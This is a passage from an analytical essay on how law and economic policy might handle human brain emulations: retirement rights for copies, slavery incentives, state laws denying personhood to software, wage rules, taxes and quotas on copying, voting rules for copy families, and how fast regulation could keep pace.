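Employers' costs would rise about 2.4-fold, not 18-fold, because firms would replace ten-hour copies with long-lived emulations. An emulation that works ten hours a day and rests for the other fourteen costs $13.70 a day and needs only one endowment, at the end of a long career. The 2.4-fold difference is the saving Hanson described from using short-lived copies, and it is roughly the most the rule could cost an employer who can use either kind of worker. Costs would rise more for some jobs, such as work that has to stay private, where a copy that forgets everything is especially useful.

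Short-lived copies would still be the cheaper option under a less generous right, with an endowment below about $8. At a 5 percent return, $8 pays for one 12,500th of human speed, or 42 minutes of experience a year. Faster economic growth could also keep short-lived copies cheaper. If the economy doubles every month, an endowment of only 60 cents pays for one-thousandth of human speed and adds about 11 percent to the cost of a ten-hour copy. The same legal guarantee could therefore end the use of short-lived copies in a slow economy but barely affect it in the fast-growing one Hanson describes.

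The reason is the number of retirees. If a firm staffs a job with a series of copies that each work ten hours, the job produces about 877 retirees a year. Running at one-thousandth speed, they need nearly as much hardware as the job itself, and each later year's retirees add as much again. A workforce that doubles every month can easily support them, but one that grows by 5 percent a year would eventually need more than 17 times as much hardware for retirees as for workers.

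The right would do little for biological workers. The emulated lawyer who took a biological lawyer's job for $5,000 a year already has hardware to run on all year, and a single $100 endowment wouldn't change what she can charge.

### Ways round the rule

An employer could restore one worker to the same morning state every day for a year and count this as a single career, so that the worker received one retirement endowment instead of 365. To prevent this, the law would have to treat each reset as the end of a copy, though it would presumably still allow emulations to be restored after a hardware failure. An employer could also pause a copy when its task ended, claim it was between assignments and never restart it. Without a minimum speed, a firm could retire its workers at one ten-billionth of human speed for a thousandth of a cent each, or perhaps two with storage.

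A subtler problem is that competition would favor workers who never claim the right. If emulations can waive it, a family that does so can offer ten hours' work for $5.70 while its rivals charge more than twice as much, and lenders will copy the family that waives. The result is the same if emulations can't waive the right but have to ask for it, because employers will look for people who don't ask. Bostrom and Shulman see this as a general weakness of consent among digital minds. One unusually compliant person can copy herself until she forms "an enormous exploited underclass", and each copy will have agreed to the terms.

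A rule could instead require the employer to deposit the endowment before the copy starts, whether or not the copy wants to retire. Copies who don't want to retire would then cost as much to hire as copies who do. If a copy chose to end its life, as Hanson expects emulations usually could, refunding the deposit to the employer would again make it cheaper to hire workers who end themselves on time. Refunding it to the copy family would have the same effect, because the family could pass the money on in lower prices. The deposit would have to go into a common fund that supports other retirees.

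This takes a choice away from emulations who sincerely regard a ten-hour copy as part of themselves and would rather spend the $100 on something else. A family of such emulations could fairly complain that the law imposes other people's philosophy on them at their expense. But if the law exempts them, competition will favour families like theirs until few others are left.

### Whether emulations would be free to stop

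Bryan Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves in effect, which would leave them unable to retire. In a 2016 post replying to Hanson, he argued that the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is uncertainty about what they can do, because an owner who can't tell laziness from inability doesn't know what to demand. Copying removes that uncertainty, since an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them "life-or-death incentives", see what they achieve, and threaten every later copy with terrible pain for doing less. He saw little reason for this to change as the economy grew, because kind treatment would become more and more expensive and people would have selected the workers for docility.

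Hanson argues that low wages leave little profit in slavery. He also notes that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain, which suggests that it doesn't motivate such workers well. Caplan had answered on Econlib that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, whereas slaves can't. Stalin's nuclear scientists did difficult technical work in fear of execution. Caplan is right that the absence of pain from free workplaces is weak evidence about unfree ones.

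Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, disputed the claim about information. If a human owner checks on the workers once a day, three or four years may pass for them between inspections, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Top managers would run even faster. McCluskey thought that a company under close human control would be too static to compete with one whose emulated managers made their own decisions, and that those managers would feel empathy for emulated employees. This is a strong objection to expecting slavery under biological owners. It is less convincing for emulated owners, who could supervise at the workers' own speed. Human slaves have often had human overseers, and being the same species didn't protect them.

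A right to retire would also weaken Hanson's point about profit. An owner who ignores the right gets ten hours of work for $5.70, while a law-abiding competitor pays $13.70 for a long-lived worker or $105.70 for a short-lived copy. The right makes illegal ownership profitable by raising the cost of lawful employment, and a more generous right would increase that profit. The authorities would therefore need to be able to look inside private computers, which Bostrom and Shulman accept. They compare enforcement to protecting children from abuse, and suggest digital inspectors that report any crime and then forget the visit, like the treaty inspectors in Shulman's earlier paper.

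Caplan thinks his forecast is good news because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. If he is right, emulations would not suffer, and the right to retire would protect no one. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, and on that view the future he forecasts would be slavery on an unprecedented scale.

### Laws that deny personhood to software

Several American states have passed laws on whether software can be a person. None of the texts below mentions brain emulations, so whether they would cover one depends on their wording.

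Idaho's law was the first, and came into force in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other governmental entities from granting or recognising personhood for a longer list of things, which also includes artificial intelligence and inanimate objects. The Utah chapter doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a lawyer for an emulation could argue that her client's intelligence is natural because it grew in a human brain and engineers only copied it. But a court might well answer that a program that thinks is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense, or that a computer is an inanimate object. Claiming to be human wouldn't help much in Utah, because the chapter defines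 a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*.

Tennessee's law leaves less room for argument. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, it became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026 and excludes "a software program", computer hardware and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code. This would exclude an emulation, which is a software program. The original bill would also have defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate removed this definition, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The sponsors had other concerns, and Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions chatbots running for office and robots heading companies.

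Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do the most damage to a right to retire. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods, which closely describes an emulation. The bill would declare all such systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, including financial accounts. Assets associated with a system would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so an emulation's retirement endowment could end up belonging to its employer. If a rich woman died while having her brain scanned, her emulation couldn't inherit her savings. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026.

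Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) shows it awaiting a Senate vote in April. It seems to have stalled there, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on technology in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed such measures. None of the measures has an expiry date or distinguishes present AI from future AI. The article recommends a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

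The article counts North Dakota among the states that have passed a ban, but Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) shows that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. The deleted text would have denied artificial intelligence both personhood and "any right personhood entails". Utah's chapter defines personhood as the rights and obligations of a person, so it is unclear whether granting a single right would break the law.

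That gap could matter, because lawyers disagree about whether personhood is a single status. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a person, so an emulation with a right to retire would be one. Under the bundle theory, personhood consists of many separate rights and duties, and a legislature might grant one without the rest. The legislature could also avoid the question by placing the duty on employers. Cruelty to animals is a crime even though animals aren't persons. A statute could similarly require anyone who creates an emulation to pay a trust, run by biological humans, to keep it running.

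Such a trust might work in Idaho, Utah or Tennessee. But if the trustees stole the money or the host switched her off, the retiree couldn't sue and would depend on a prosecutor or a charity to act for her. Legislators can repeal any of these laws, so the laws don't settle what will happen decades from now. They do support Caplan's prediction that legal systems would at first refuse to treat emulations as human.

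### Living on someone else's computer

Even with full legal rights, a retiree would live on a machine that somebody else operates. A host that takes $5 a year from each of a million retirees could store them all instead of running them, and keep most of the $5 million. None of them would notice, because a stored mind isn't aware of time passing. A host could also run them at half the promised speed and show them a false clock. Hanson expects emulations to spend time in simulations that they can't tell apart from reality, so checking the date from inside a simulation wouldn't be enough.

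Retirees could reduce the danger by keeping saved copies with several hosts, paying outside inspectors, and relying on working members of their own copy family, who would have plenty of time to notice a fraud. None of these precautions helps if an attacker takes the hardware. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker who kills a country's biological population destroys its production, but one who captures its computers can delete the minds on them and install his own workers. Retirees would be the obvious minds to delete because they produce nothing.

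Bostrom and Shulman share Caplan's worry that upheavals at digital speed would give biological humans too many chances to lose everything. Retirees who run slowly would be far more exposed, because someone at one-thousandth speed would need her endowment and her host to survive for 50,000 calendar years to live another fifty subjective years.

### Too slow to object

Hanson compares retired emulations to ghosts. They would share virtual spaces with workers but be visible only to workers who asked to see them. He expects slower emulations to have lower status, and expects even the slowest workers to run faster than one-thousandth of human speed. A retiree at that speed would rank below every worker and run a million times slower than the typical one.

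At that ratio she can't take part in politics. A lobbyist running at speed 1,000 could spend a subjective year drafting a law to cancel the endowments while the retiree experienced 32 seconds. The workers live through 114 years for every hour of her life, so the friends who promised to look after her might themselves retire within that hour.

Workers who expect to retire soon have a reason to defend those who already have. If most work goes to copies that each run for ten hours and then have a right to retire, most of the workforce will need that right within ten hours. Few biological workers have been so close to needing their pensions. But this support depends on workers caring about what happens after their shift, and without compulsory deposits, competition would select for workers who don't.

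A retiree could also have someone wake a saved copy of her at speed 1,000 whenever a threat arose, so that an advocate with exactly her interests could argue her case in time. Ten subjective hours would cost $5.70, more than her annual income of $5. The advocate would then have a right to retire too, and funding it at a 5 percent return would take another $100. Retirees would have to pool their money to share a few advocates, and trust those advocates to act in their interests.

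## Rules on pay, copying and votes

A right to retire would leave a working emulation's wage close to her running cost. In the lawyer example with a demand elasticity of 2, free copying replaces a million biological lawyers earning $100,000 with 400 million emulated ones earning $5,000, just enough to pay for their hardware. Governments could change this result in different ways by setting wages, taxing or limiting copying, or changing the voting rules.

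### A minimum wage

Suppose a law sets a minimum wage of $10,000 a year for lawyers. Clients then hire 100 million lawyers instead of 400 million, so 300 million copies never exist. Each emulation with a job has $5,000 left after paying for her hardware, and clients bear the cost.

The law barely helps biological lawyers, who could now earn a tenth of their old pay instead of a twentieth. A minimum of $100,000 would restore the old price, but clients would then choose on quality alone, and they could hire a copy of the best lawyer in the world for the price of an average biological one.

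Employers might also take the extra money back. An emulation willing to work for $5,000 a year would give up as much as $5,000 of a $10,000 salary to get the job, so her employer could charge her $10,000 for hardware that costs $5,000. The owners of company towns recovered wages similarly, through rents and shop prices. Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wage laws among the rules that may have to "reach inside computers" once most economic activity happens there.

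Hanson's main objection is that a high legal wage encourages slavery. His post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* borrows the economist Paul Krugman's argument that nobody gains much by enslaving a worker whose free wage barely covers his food and housing. By 1300, when Europe was crowded and poor, serfdom had died out. In the sixteenth century, gunpowder let Russians settle the steppe. Land became plentiful and workers scarce, so landowners tied peasants to the land to avoid paying them more. Hanson argues that if an emulation costs $10 a year and the market wage is $100, the gap would tempt criminals to run stolen copies as slaves on secret computers.

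The hidden workers might be willing. Hanson argued about this by email in 2006 with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked the 1994 essay in a book. Hanson imagined an emulation called John Smith who needs 10,000 employees. The legal wage is $100 a year and hardware costs $1 per worker. Smith can pay strangers $1 million, or he can run 10,000 copies of himself, who won't complain to anyone, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers.

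A simple condition shows what enforcement would take. Let w be the legal wage, c the running cost, h the yearly cost of hiding one copy, p the chance that inspectors find it in a given year, and F the fine. Hiding a copy pays when

w − c > h + pF

With a wage of $10,000, a running cost of $5,000, hiding costs of $500 and a 1 percent chance of discovery, the fine has to exceed $450,000 per copy to deter a firm from hiding copies. A firm with 10,000 hidden copies would then owe more than $4.5 billion, which few could pay. If inspectors found a tenth of hidden copies each year, a fine of about $45,000 per copy would be enough.

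Hughes replied that people already evade wage and tax laws, and that the remedy is better enforcement. He said he drove above the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years, but that a tracker in each car could cheaply catch every offence. Voters would then have to decide whether they wanted the speed limit. Hanson thought that stopping John Smith would require inspecting every computer able to run emulations efficiently, or accurately estimating how many workers each product needs. He found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages above ten times their unregulated level. That would be $50,000 in the lawyer illustration, but he gave no calculation to support the tenfold limit.

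Hanson's solution is to let wages fall until slavery is barely profitable. The Russian case supports his claim about motives, but the landowners had the state's support, whereas John Smith would have to hide from it. Low wages also remove only part of the motive. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. When wages are at subsistence, there is little income to steal, but an owner may still want a worker who can't refuse an order or leave with a secret. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them, and an employer who can copy anyone can choose docile people.

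Hughes also proposed limiting the working week to 50 hours and requiring emulations to spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on unpaid pursuits of their own. If the lawyers had previously worked all the time, the 30 percent rule would raise the price of a full year's work to about $7,100. Clients would buy 196 million years of work instead of 400 million, which would take 280 million lawyers, each working 70 percent of the time. Employers would find free time harder to take back than money, but they would still save about $2,100 a year on each copy they hid.

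### A tax on each copy

Hanson wrote in 1994 that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians should tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax than without it, but faster than in a world without uploads.

With a tax of $5,000 on each emulated lawyer, clients pay $10,000 and the lawyer keeps $5,000. The number of lawyers falls from 400 million to 100 million, and the government collects $500 billion a year. A cartel of emulated lawyers would have chosen the same price and gained the same surplus, so a higher tax would raise less. A tax of $10,000, for example, would raise about $444 billion.

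Biological lawyers used to earn $100 billion in total. Whether the tax can replace that income depends on demand.

| Elasticity of demand | Lawyers after the tax | Revenue | Revenue compared with lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 million | $500 billion | five times |
| 1 | 10 million | $50 billion | half |
| 0.5 | about 3.2 million | about $16 billion | about a sixth |

A heavy tax is also wasteful. With an elasticity of 2, it raises $500 billion a year but costs clients about $1 trillion, counting both the higher price and the contracts they no longer buy. At the same elasticity, a tax of only $50 would leave 392 million lawyers in work and raise $19.6 billion, enough to pay each of the million displaced lawyers about $19,600 a year. Hiding a copy to avoid the tax would save only $50. With an elasticity of 0.5, however, the $50 tax would pay each displaced lawyer only about $220 a year.

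In this illustration, the emulated lawyers who exist take home $5,000 with or without the tax. Clients pay it, and 300 million lawyers who would otherwise exist are never created. Hanson's remark that the tax takes from the poor to pay the relatively rich therefore seems to depend on counting those possible lawyers among the poor. He took that view in his debate with Hughes, where he counted uploads prevented from existing as the poorest group of all. If the tax were introduced after all 400 million were working, 300 million would lose their jobs and then their hardware, which would give them the same reason to revolt as Shulman's Alices.

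Hughes wanted to move money from rich to poor, whatever their number or physical form. Hanson replied that "poor" could mean at least five groups. A lawyer with a million copies heads a family with an income of $5 billion, yet each member has only $5,000. A biological human with $15,000 has three times as much as each copy, but if she needs $20,000 to live, she can't pay her bills, while the copies can pay theirs. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately. He also thought that high human living costs should count for much less when a person refuses to upload. But uploading would only cut her costs, and unless she belonged to one of the winning families, she still couldn't earn enough to cover them.

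A basic income, paid equally to everyone, doesn't work either. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that copying could exhaust it if digital minds had the same claim to it as humans. Dividing the $500 billion among 100 million emulated lawyers and a million biological ones gives each about $4,950. A biological human can't live on that, while an emulation gets nearly all her tax back and can accept a wage of $5,050, so copying starts again. Giving more to those who would benefit more would be worse for humans, because a sum that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that governments would have to favour humans over minds with at least an equal claim, restrict digital reproduction, or combine the two.

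The tax must also depend on running time, not on the number of copies. An emulation at speed 1,000 does the work of a thousand lawyers for $5 million a year, so a flat tax of $5,000 per copy adds only $5 to the price of each lawyer's worth of work. The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, hoped that taxing rapid reproduction would lead emulations to invest more in fewer offspring, but a flat tax might lead them to run fewer copies faster.

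### Quotas, licences and a duty to provide

Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if anyone could pour garden waste into a machine and take out a baby every few minutes. They expect governments would restrict births, since otherwise a few irresponsible parents would bankrupt the welfare system. They suggest issuing a limited number of permits, or requiring parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs. They argue that if such rules would be fair to humans with this ability, similar rules may be fair to digital minds.

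A quota of 100 million lawyers raises the price to $10,000, just as the tax does, and makes each permit worth $5,000 a year. If the government auctions the permits, it collects the same $500 billion. If it gives them to existing copy families, those families become rich and newcomers can't enter. If it gives 100 permits to each of the million displaced lawyers, each lawyer can rent them out for a total of $500,000 a year, five times their old salary.

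A quota protects human wages better than a tax when the economy grows. If demand for legal work quadruples, a fixed tax keeps the price at $10,000 and the number of lawyers rises to 400 million. A fixed quota keeps the number at 100 million, so the price rises to $20,000, which biological lawyers could also charge. But the higher price raises the gain from hiding a copy from $5,000 to $15,000. Like the tax, the quota has to count running time, since 100 million lawyers at speed 1,000 would do the work of 100 billion.

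Licences would set conditions for copying instead of limiting the number of copies. A regulator might ask for proof of consent, a reliable host and a job. Bostrom and Shulman want rules on reproduction partly because companies and states that create minds may lack the feelings that usually lead parents to care for their children. Licences could prevent many miserable lives, but anyone who met the conditions could keep copying, so wages would fall to the cost of running an emulation plus the cost of complying with the licence.

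A duty to provide for each copy would also leave wages low. At a 5 percent return, a bond of $100,000 pays to run a copy at human speed forever. If she works forever, the bond just replaces the $5,000 a year that someone would have paid for her hardware anyway, and her creator can recover his money by charging clients $5,000 a year. If she retires after 20 years, he has to charge about $8,000 a year. The bond protects her and the taxpayer if he goes bankrupt, but it does very little to protect the wages of biological lawyers.

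None of these rules stops a few families from taking most of the jobs. Hanson pointed out that preventing this would also require a strict limit on copies of each individual. With a limit of 100 per original, the 100 million permits would go to copies of at least a million different people, which would let many more uploaded workers earn a living. But clients would lose access to most copies of the very best lawyers.

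Hanson wrote that keeping wages well above hardware costs would require population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today". He believes that creating someone whose life is worth living is good, so the vast number of such lives these controls would prevent is a reason against them, though perhaps not a decisive one. Hughes answered that only existing people have rights. He compared labour standards for uploads to laws that send children to school instead of factories, which also reduce the financial incentive to have children. Someone who shares Hanson's view will want much more evidence that a quota prevents serious harm than someone who agrees with Hughes.

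### One person with a million copies

If every copy can vote, whoever copies fastest can win an election. In a country with 10 million biological voters, a candidate could create slightly more than 10 million copies of herself in 24 doublings. Running them for the hour it takes to vote would cost about $5.7 million, if she could rent enough hardware. Requiring voters to have lived in the country for a calendar year would raise the cost to $50 billion. But copies with jobs pay for themselves, so emulations could come to outnumber biological voters without anyone planning it. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a majority would control both welfare payments and property law.

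Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the mass production of minds that reliably support a cause. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong post asking for suggestions on democracy among emulations, similarly argued that giving each copy a vote would severely restrict legal copying. The commenter added that people rich enough to run copies would still want them, so a huge majority of copies might end up without votes.

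*3. Uploading* (Dearnaley, 2023) proposes that an upload inherit the vote of the person it came from and share that single vote with all later copies. If the scan leaves the biological person alive, he or she shares it too.

The table compares the proposals in a country where Dana, an emulation, has a million copies and 900,000 other people have one vote each.

| Rule | Votes held by Dana's family | Result |
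|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | just over 1 million | Dana's family wins every election |
| One vote per original (Dearnaley) | 1 | The family has almost no influence |
| A creator shares her vote with her copies (Shulman and Bostrom) | 1 | The same total, though members may have unequal shares |
| Less power for illegal copies (Bostrom and Shulman) | just over 1 million if all are legal | The result depends on the copying laws |
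| Two chambers (Hughes) | A majority in one, 1 vote in the other | Each side can block the other |

Dearnaley leaves open how copies divide their vote. Suppose anyone who makes a copy gives it half of her own share. If Dana makes one copy, and that copy makes all the others, Dana keeps half a vote while a million copies share the other half. Equal shares seem fairer, but then a thief who steals Dana's scan and makes a million copies reduces her vote to about a millionth. Giving illegal copies no share would protect her. This rule is a stricter version of Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion.

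The harder problem is fairness to the copies. After 20 years apart, they might have different jobs, friends and political opinions, and Hanson thought copies would diverge quickly enough that they should mostly count separately. Besides limiting votes, Dearnaley's rule would make a family share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, so torturing one of Dana's copies would count for about a millionth as much as torturing a biological human. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, which makes this weighting very hard to accept. A country could adopt Dearnaley's voting rule and still give every copy full protection from harm.

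Dearnaley's voting rule might also be unstable. If a thousand families of copies did most of the world's work, trillions of emulations could have a thousand votes between them. In the comments on his essay, he argues that an advanced society can't tolerate even small numbers of angry people with technical skills, because they could do enormous damage. That is a strong reason not to leave nearly all skilled workers without political influence. A reader suggested powering down the troublemakers, but that would work only if they didn't control the power supply.

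Hughes suggested, only as a possibility, having two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. If each running copy counted as a body, Dana would control the chamber of bodies but couldn't take anybody's property without the consent of the chamber of personalities. Biological voters couldn't raise taxes on emulations without her consent either. This arrangement would protect existing rights better than it would create new ones, so the rules in force when it began would matter a great deal.

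Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating digital minds so that a large majority of them want to preserve human rights and property. For emulations, this could mean copying people who already hold those views. They ask whether people would accept similar methods for shaping children's values, and admit that detailed control over someone's inclinations may be wrong in itself. Choosing whom to copy interferes less than rewriting a mind, but emulations can still change their opinions over a long subjective life.

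### Limits on speed and enhancement

A copy family limited to a single vote could still be rich, persuasive and very fast. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that free speech may need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires can spend. Dearnaley wants broader restrictions because uploads would have the advantages of software, such as speed and copying, but ordinary human motives. He points to Stalin as evidence that having human values doesn't make someone care about other humans. Without restrictions, he expects uploads to outcompete biological humans so badly that people would live biologically only long enough to have children, then upload.

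He would ban most of these advantages or allow them only under conditions, such as giving up mental privacy, being altered to care more about others, or living under close supervision. Most uploads would benefit from these limits too, because whoever improved fastest could dominate all the rest. He doubts that minds whose intelligence differs by more than a factor of two or three could share a society safely unless a trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload enforced the law.

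This remedy requires safe superhuman AI to exist before uploads start to improve themselves. Dearnaley accepts this, and considers uploading without such AI more dangerous than AI without uploading. But an AI able to police every upload could probably also do the uploads' jobs, and biological workers would then lose their wages to it whatever the rules on uploads.

A speed limit on its own wouldn't protect wages. Running cost is roughly proportional to speed, so 400 million emulated lawyers at human speed would do the same work as 400,000 at 1,000 times human speed, for about the same cost. The limit would protect politics, because emulations could no longer go through forty generations in one calendar year, and biological legislators would have time to read one bill before emulations had drafted the next.

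A limit on how fast emulations can run would mean a longer wait for everyone who depends on slow, sequential work. If a drug takes one researcher ten years of thought, a thousand researchers at human speed may not find it much sooner, while one emulation running 1,000 times faster would need less than four days of thinking. The limit would also deprive emulations of most of the life they could have lived in each calendar year. The temptation to cheat would be greatest in research, because a firm that secretly broke the limit would finish its inventions first.

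Limits on enhancement affect wages by protecting faithful emulations, such as emulated lawyers, from altered rivals who draft more contracts for the same money. They don't help biological lawyers, who have already lost their jobs to faithful emulations.

### Separate territories

Biological humans could instead keep part of the world to themselves. Lawyers there could still earn $100,000 if the government also banned legal work sent in from outside, but their clients would pay 20 times the outside price. If the ban covered every kind of work, people could go on producing what they produced before, as in Restrepo's zone without AI, but only as long as they could keep their land and energy.

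During the 2006 debate, another participant, Russell Wallace, proposed that uploads and biological humans live in separate regions under a powerful AI that would stop either side from interfering with the other. Hughes objected that outsiders sometimes have good reason to intervene, for example when a government abuses its people. He also asked who would control the AI. It would be a monarch, even if a kind one, unless people could replace it, in which case it would be part of a democratic world government that would still have to settle the disputes that separation was supposed to avoid.

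Separation also becomes more dangerous as the economies diverge. If the emulation economy doubles every 18 months and the human territory's economy doesn't grow, the ratio between them will increase about 100-fold in ten years. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar danger in space, where a society with access to new resources could outgrow the others until they were powerless in a conflict. It might not need to attack early, because coercion would become easier later.

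Hanson warned in 1994 against banishing uploads "into space, the seas, or the attic", since groups that live apart are more likely to fight. He also warned against especially heavy taxes on uploads. The same concern applies to quotas and shared votes that single out emulations, because such rules give them a common grievance and a clear opponent. Rules that apply to anyone who copies themselves, in line with Shulman and Bostrom's test, would probably cause less resentment than rules that target only emulations.

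Smaller demands would also be easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that giving humans 0.01 percent of all resources could be more than 90 percent as good for them as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. That share would equal today's world output only once the economy had grown 10,000-fold, which would take about 20 years if it doubled every 18 months. Until then, biological humans without other assets would need a much larger share, so a tax to support them would have to start high and fall as the economy grew.

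## Whether protections could be in place before emulations outnumber humans

Taxes, quotas and voting rules can protect biological humans only if governments adopt them while biological humans still control those governments. How long humans keep that control depends on how fast emulations multiply.

### The time available

Growth from 1,000 emulations to 8 billion, roughly the number of biological humans, takes 23 doublings.

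| Emulations | Biological humans per emulation | Time to equal numbers, doubling yearly | Doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 million | 23 years | 23 months |
| 1 million | 8,000 | 13 years | 13 months |
| 80 million | 100 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 800 million | 10 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

Emulations would be rare for most of this time. If their number doubled every month, biological humans would still outnumber them 100 to 1 less than seven months before the two populations were equal, so many voters would have had little reason to think about the subject. In Hanson's growth model, the machine workforce doubles about every ten months, so 23 doublings would take about 19 years.

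The number of emulations would probably double most slowly at first. By the LessWrong memo's estimate, all the AI computing power projected for the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, and today's factories cannot double the world's stock of chips in a month. Legislators might therefore have several years of slow growth before the number of emulations starts rising much faster.

Comparing population sizes also doesn't account for speed. If emulations run 1,000 times faster than humans, about 8 million of them experience as much time each year as all 8 billion biological humans. The emulation population reaches that size after 13 doublings, which takes 13 months if it doubles monthly.

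### How long laws and treaties have taken

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which successfully phased out those gases, in September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989, more than fourteen years after the warning. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force forty months later, in August 2024, and most of its duties applied only after that. If enough hardware could be built, emulations that doubled every month would multiply about a trillionfold in forty months.

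Both laws would have arrived in time if emulations doubled every year, and far too late if they doubled every month.

Governments sometimes move faster. In February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Eleven months later the Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature. But the protocol did not come into force until March 2001, and it binds only the countries that ratified it. United Nations talks on a worldwide ban ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. Human cloning was also easy to give up because no industry depended on it, whereas emulations would earn money from the start.

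Legislatures can save time by passing a law early and tying it to a later event. Several American states had abortion bans ready in case the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and some took effect the day it did so, in June 2022. A law on emulations could take effect when the thousandth one starts running. The number of emulations would then have to double 23 times to exceed the number of humans, which would leave time to fix the law's mistakes. If the law took effect only when emulations equalled 1 percent of the human population, fewer than seven doublings would remain.

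### Lawmaking at a thousand times human speed

Emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience a calendar month as about 83 years. If their population doubled every month, its growth would seem slower to them than the world's population growth in the twentieth century. They would have plenty of time to debate their laws, but biological legislators would have only a month to respond to each doubling.

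For emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, a parliament's three-month public consultation would last 250 years. They couldn't wait a year for a human court to decide a commercial dispute, so they would settle it among themselves. By the time the court ruled, several generations of business practice might be based on their settlement. Governments would have to appoint emulated judges and officials to keep up, but a minister who checked on such an official once a week would have 19 years of work to review each time.

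Some people who favour uploading hope to be among the first emulations, so that they can influence the culture, law and technology of the new society, or at least choose its starting conditions carefully. They also expect people to put a huge amount of thought into planning once uploading looks practical. They are probably right about the amount, since a thousand emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could do about 83,000 years of work on a treaty in one month.

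Others reply that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, that uploading would allow larger differences than ever, and that people therefore need a plan now. The time needed for ratification supports their view, because however good the emulations' draft is, biological ministers and voters still have to read it, trust it and agree to it at biological speed. Bostrom and Shulman similarly expect digital minds in general to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them. Clever advisers can remove errors and bias from a negotiation, but two governments that want different things may still refuse to compromise.

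### Would delaying uploading help?

In 1994, Hanson opposed banning or postponing uploading to gain time. He argued that computers would keep improving during the delay, making the eventual change more sudden and more unequal, and that a sudden change would raise the risk of war and unrest. He also thought a ban probably wouldn't hold. Without a world government or a strong treaty, somebody would develop uploads in a country that allowed them, and even a world government might miss people who uploaded in secret.

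He didn't think delay makes every technology more disruptive. In a footnote he suggested that nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would probably be less sudden if it arrived later, because ordinary manufacturing would have partly caught up by then. Emulation has less of a halfway stage, because a brain model that gets important details wrong may go mad and won't be able to do part of a lawyer's job.

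To illustrate his argument about suddenness, suppose a company could run 1,000 emulations today, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. After a 20-year delay, the same money would run about a million. That skips ten of the 23 doublings needed for emulations to outnumber humans, so if their number doubled every month, they would do so after 13 months instead of 23. If computing power per dollar improved as slowly as it did for ordinary microprocessors after 2008, the same delay would skip only two or three doublings.

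In this example, the delay adds twenty years at the beginning and removes ten months of warning at the end. That is a very good exchange if governments use the twenty years to agree on rules. It is a bad one if they do nothing, or if only careful countries wait and the first emulations therefore belong to a country that cares less about protecting anyone. Hanson preferred to speed up the technology, and he advised reformers to start building public acceptance and suitable institutions before it arrived. Those preparations would be just as useful during a delay.

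### Agreeing, enforcing and keeping

Governments have to agree on a protection, enforce it, and keep it after the humans it protects have become a small minority. They may be slow to agree, but they only have to do so once. Enforcing the protection is expensive, but a rapidly growing economy can pay for it.

Keeping the protection is the hardest task because it never ends and because biological humans have less power to defend it every year. With monthly doubling, they fall from half of the population to about a thousandth in ten months. Their votes, taxes and labour, which governments usually respond to, all become less important at the same time. Retired emulations could stay numerous, but they would run too slowly to follow events. Many fast generations of emulations would endanger every other protection as well as human property, since each generation can reconsider all of them.

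### Finding hidden computers

Inspectors could detect emulations most easily at the beginning. If one emulation needs 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each, it uses up to 14 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. Nobody could hide a thousand such emulations. If hardware improves until one 700-watt chip is enough, a thousand emulations would use about as much power as 600 homes and fit into an ordinary building.

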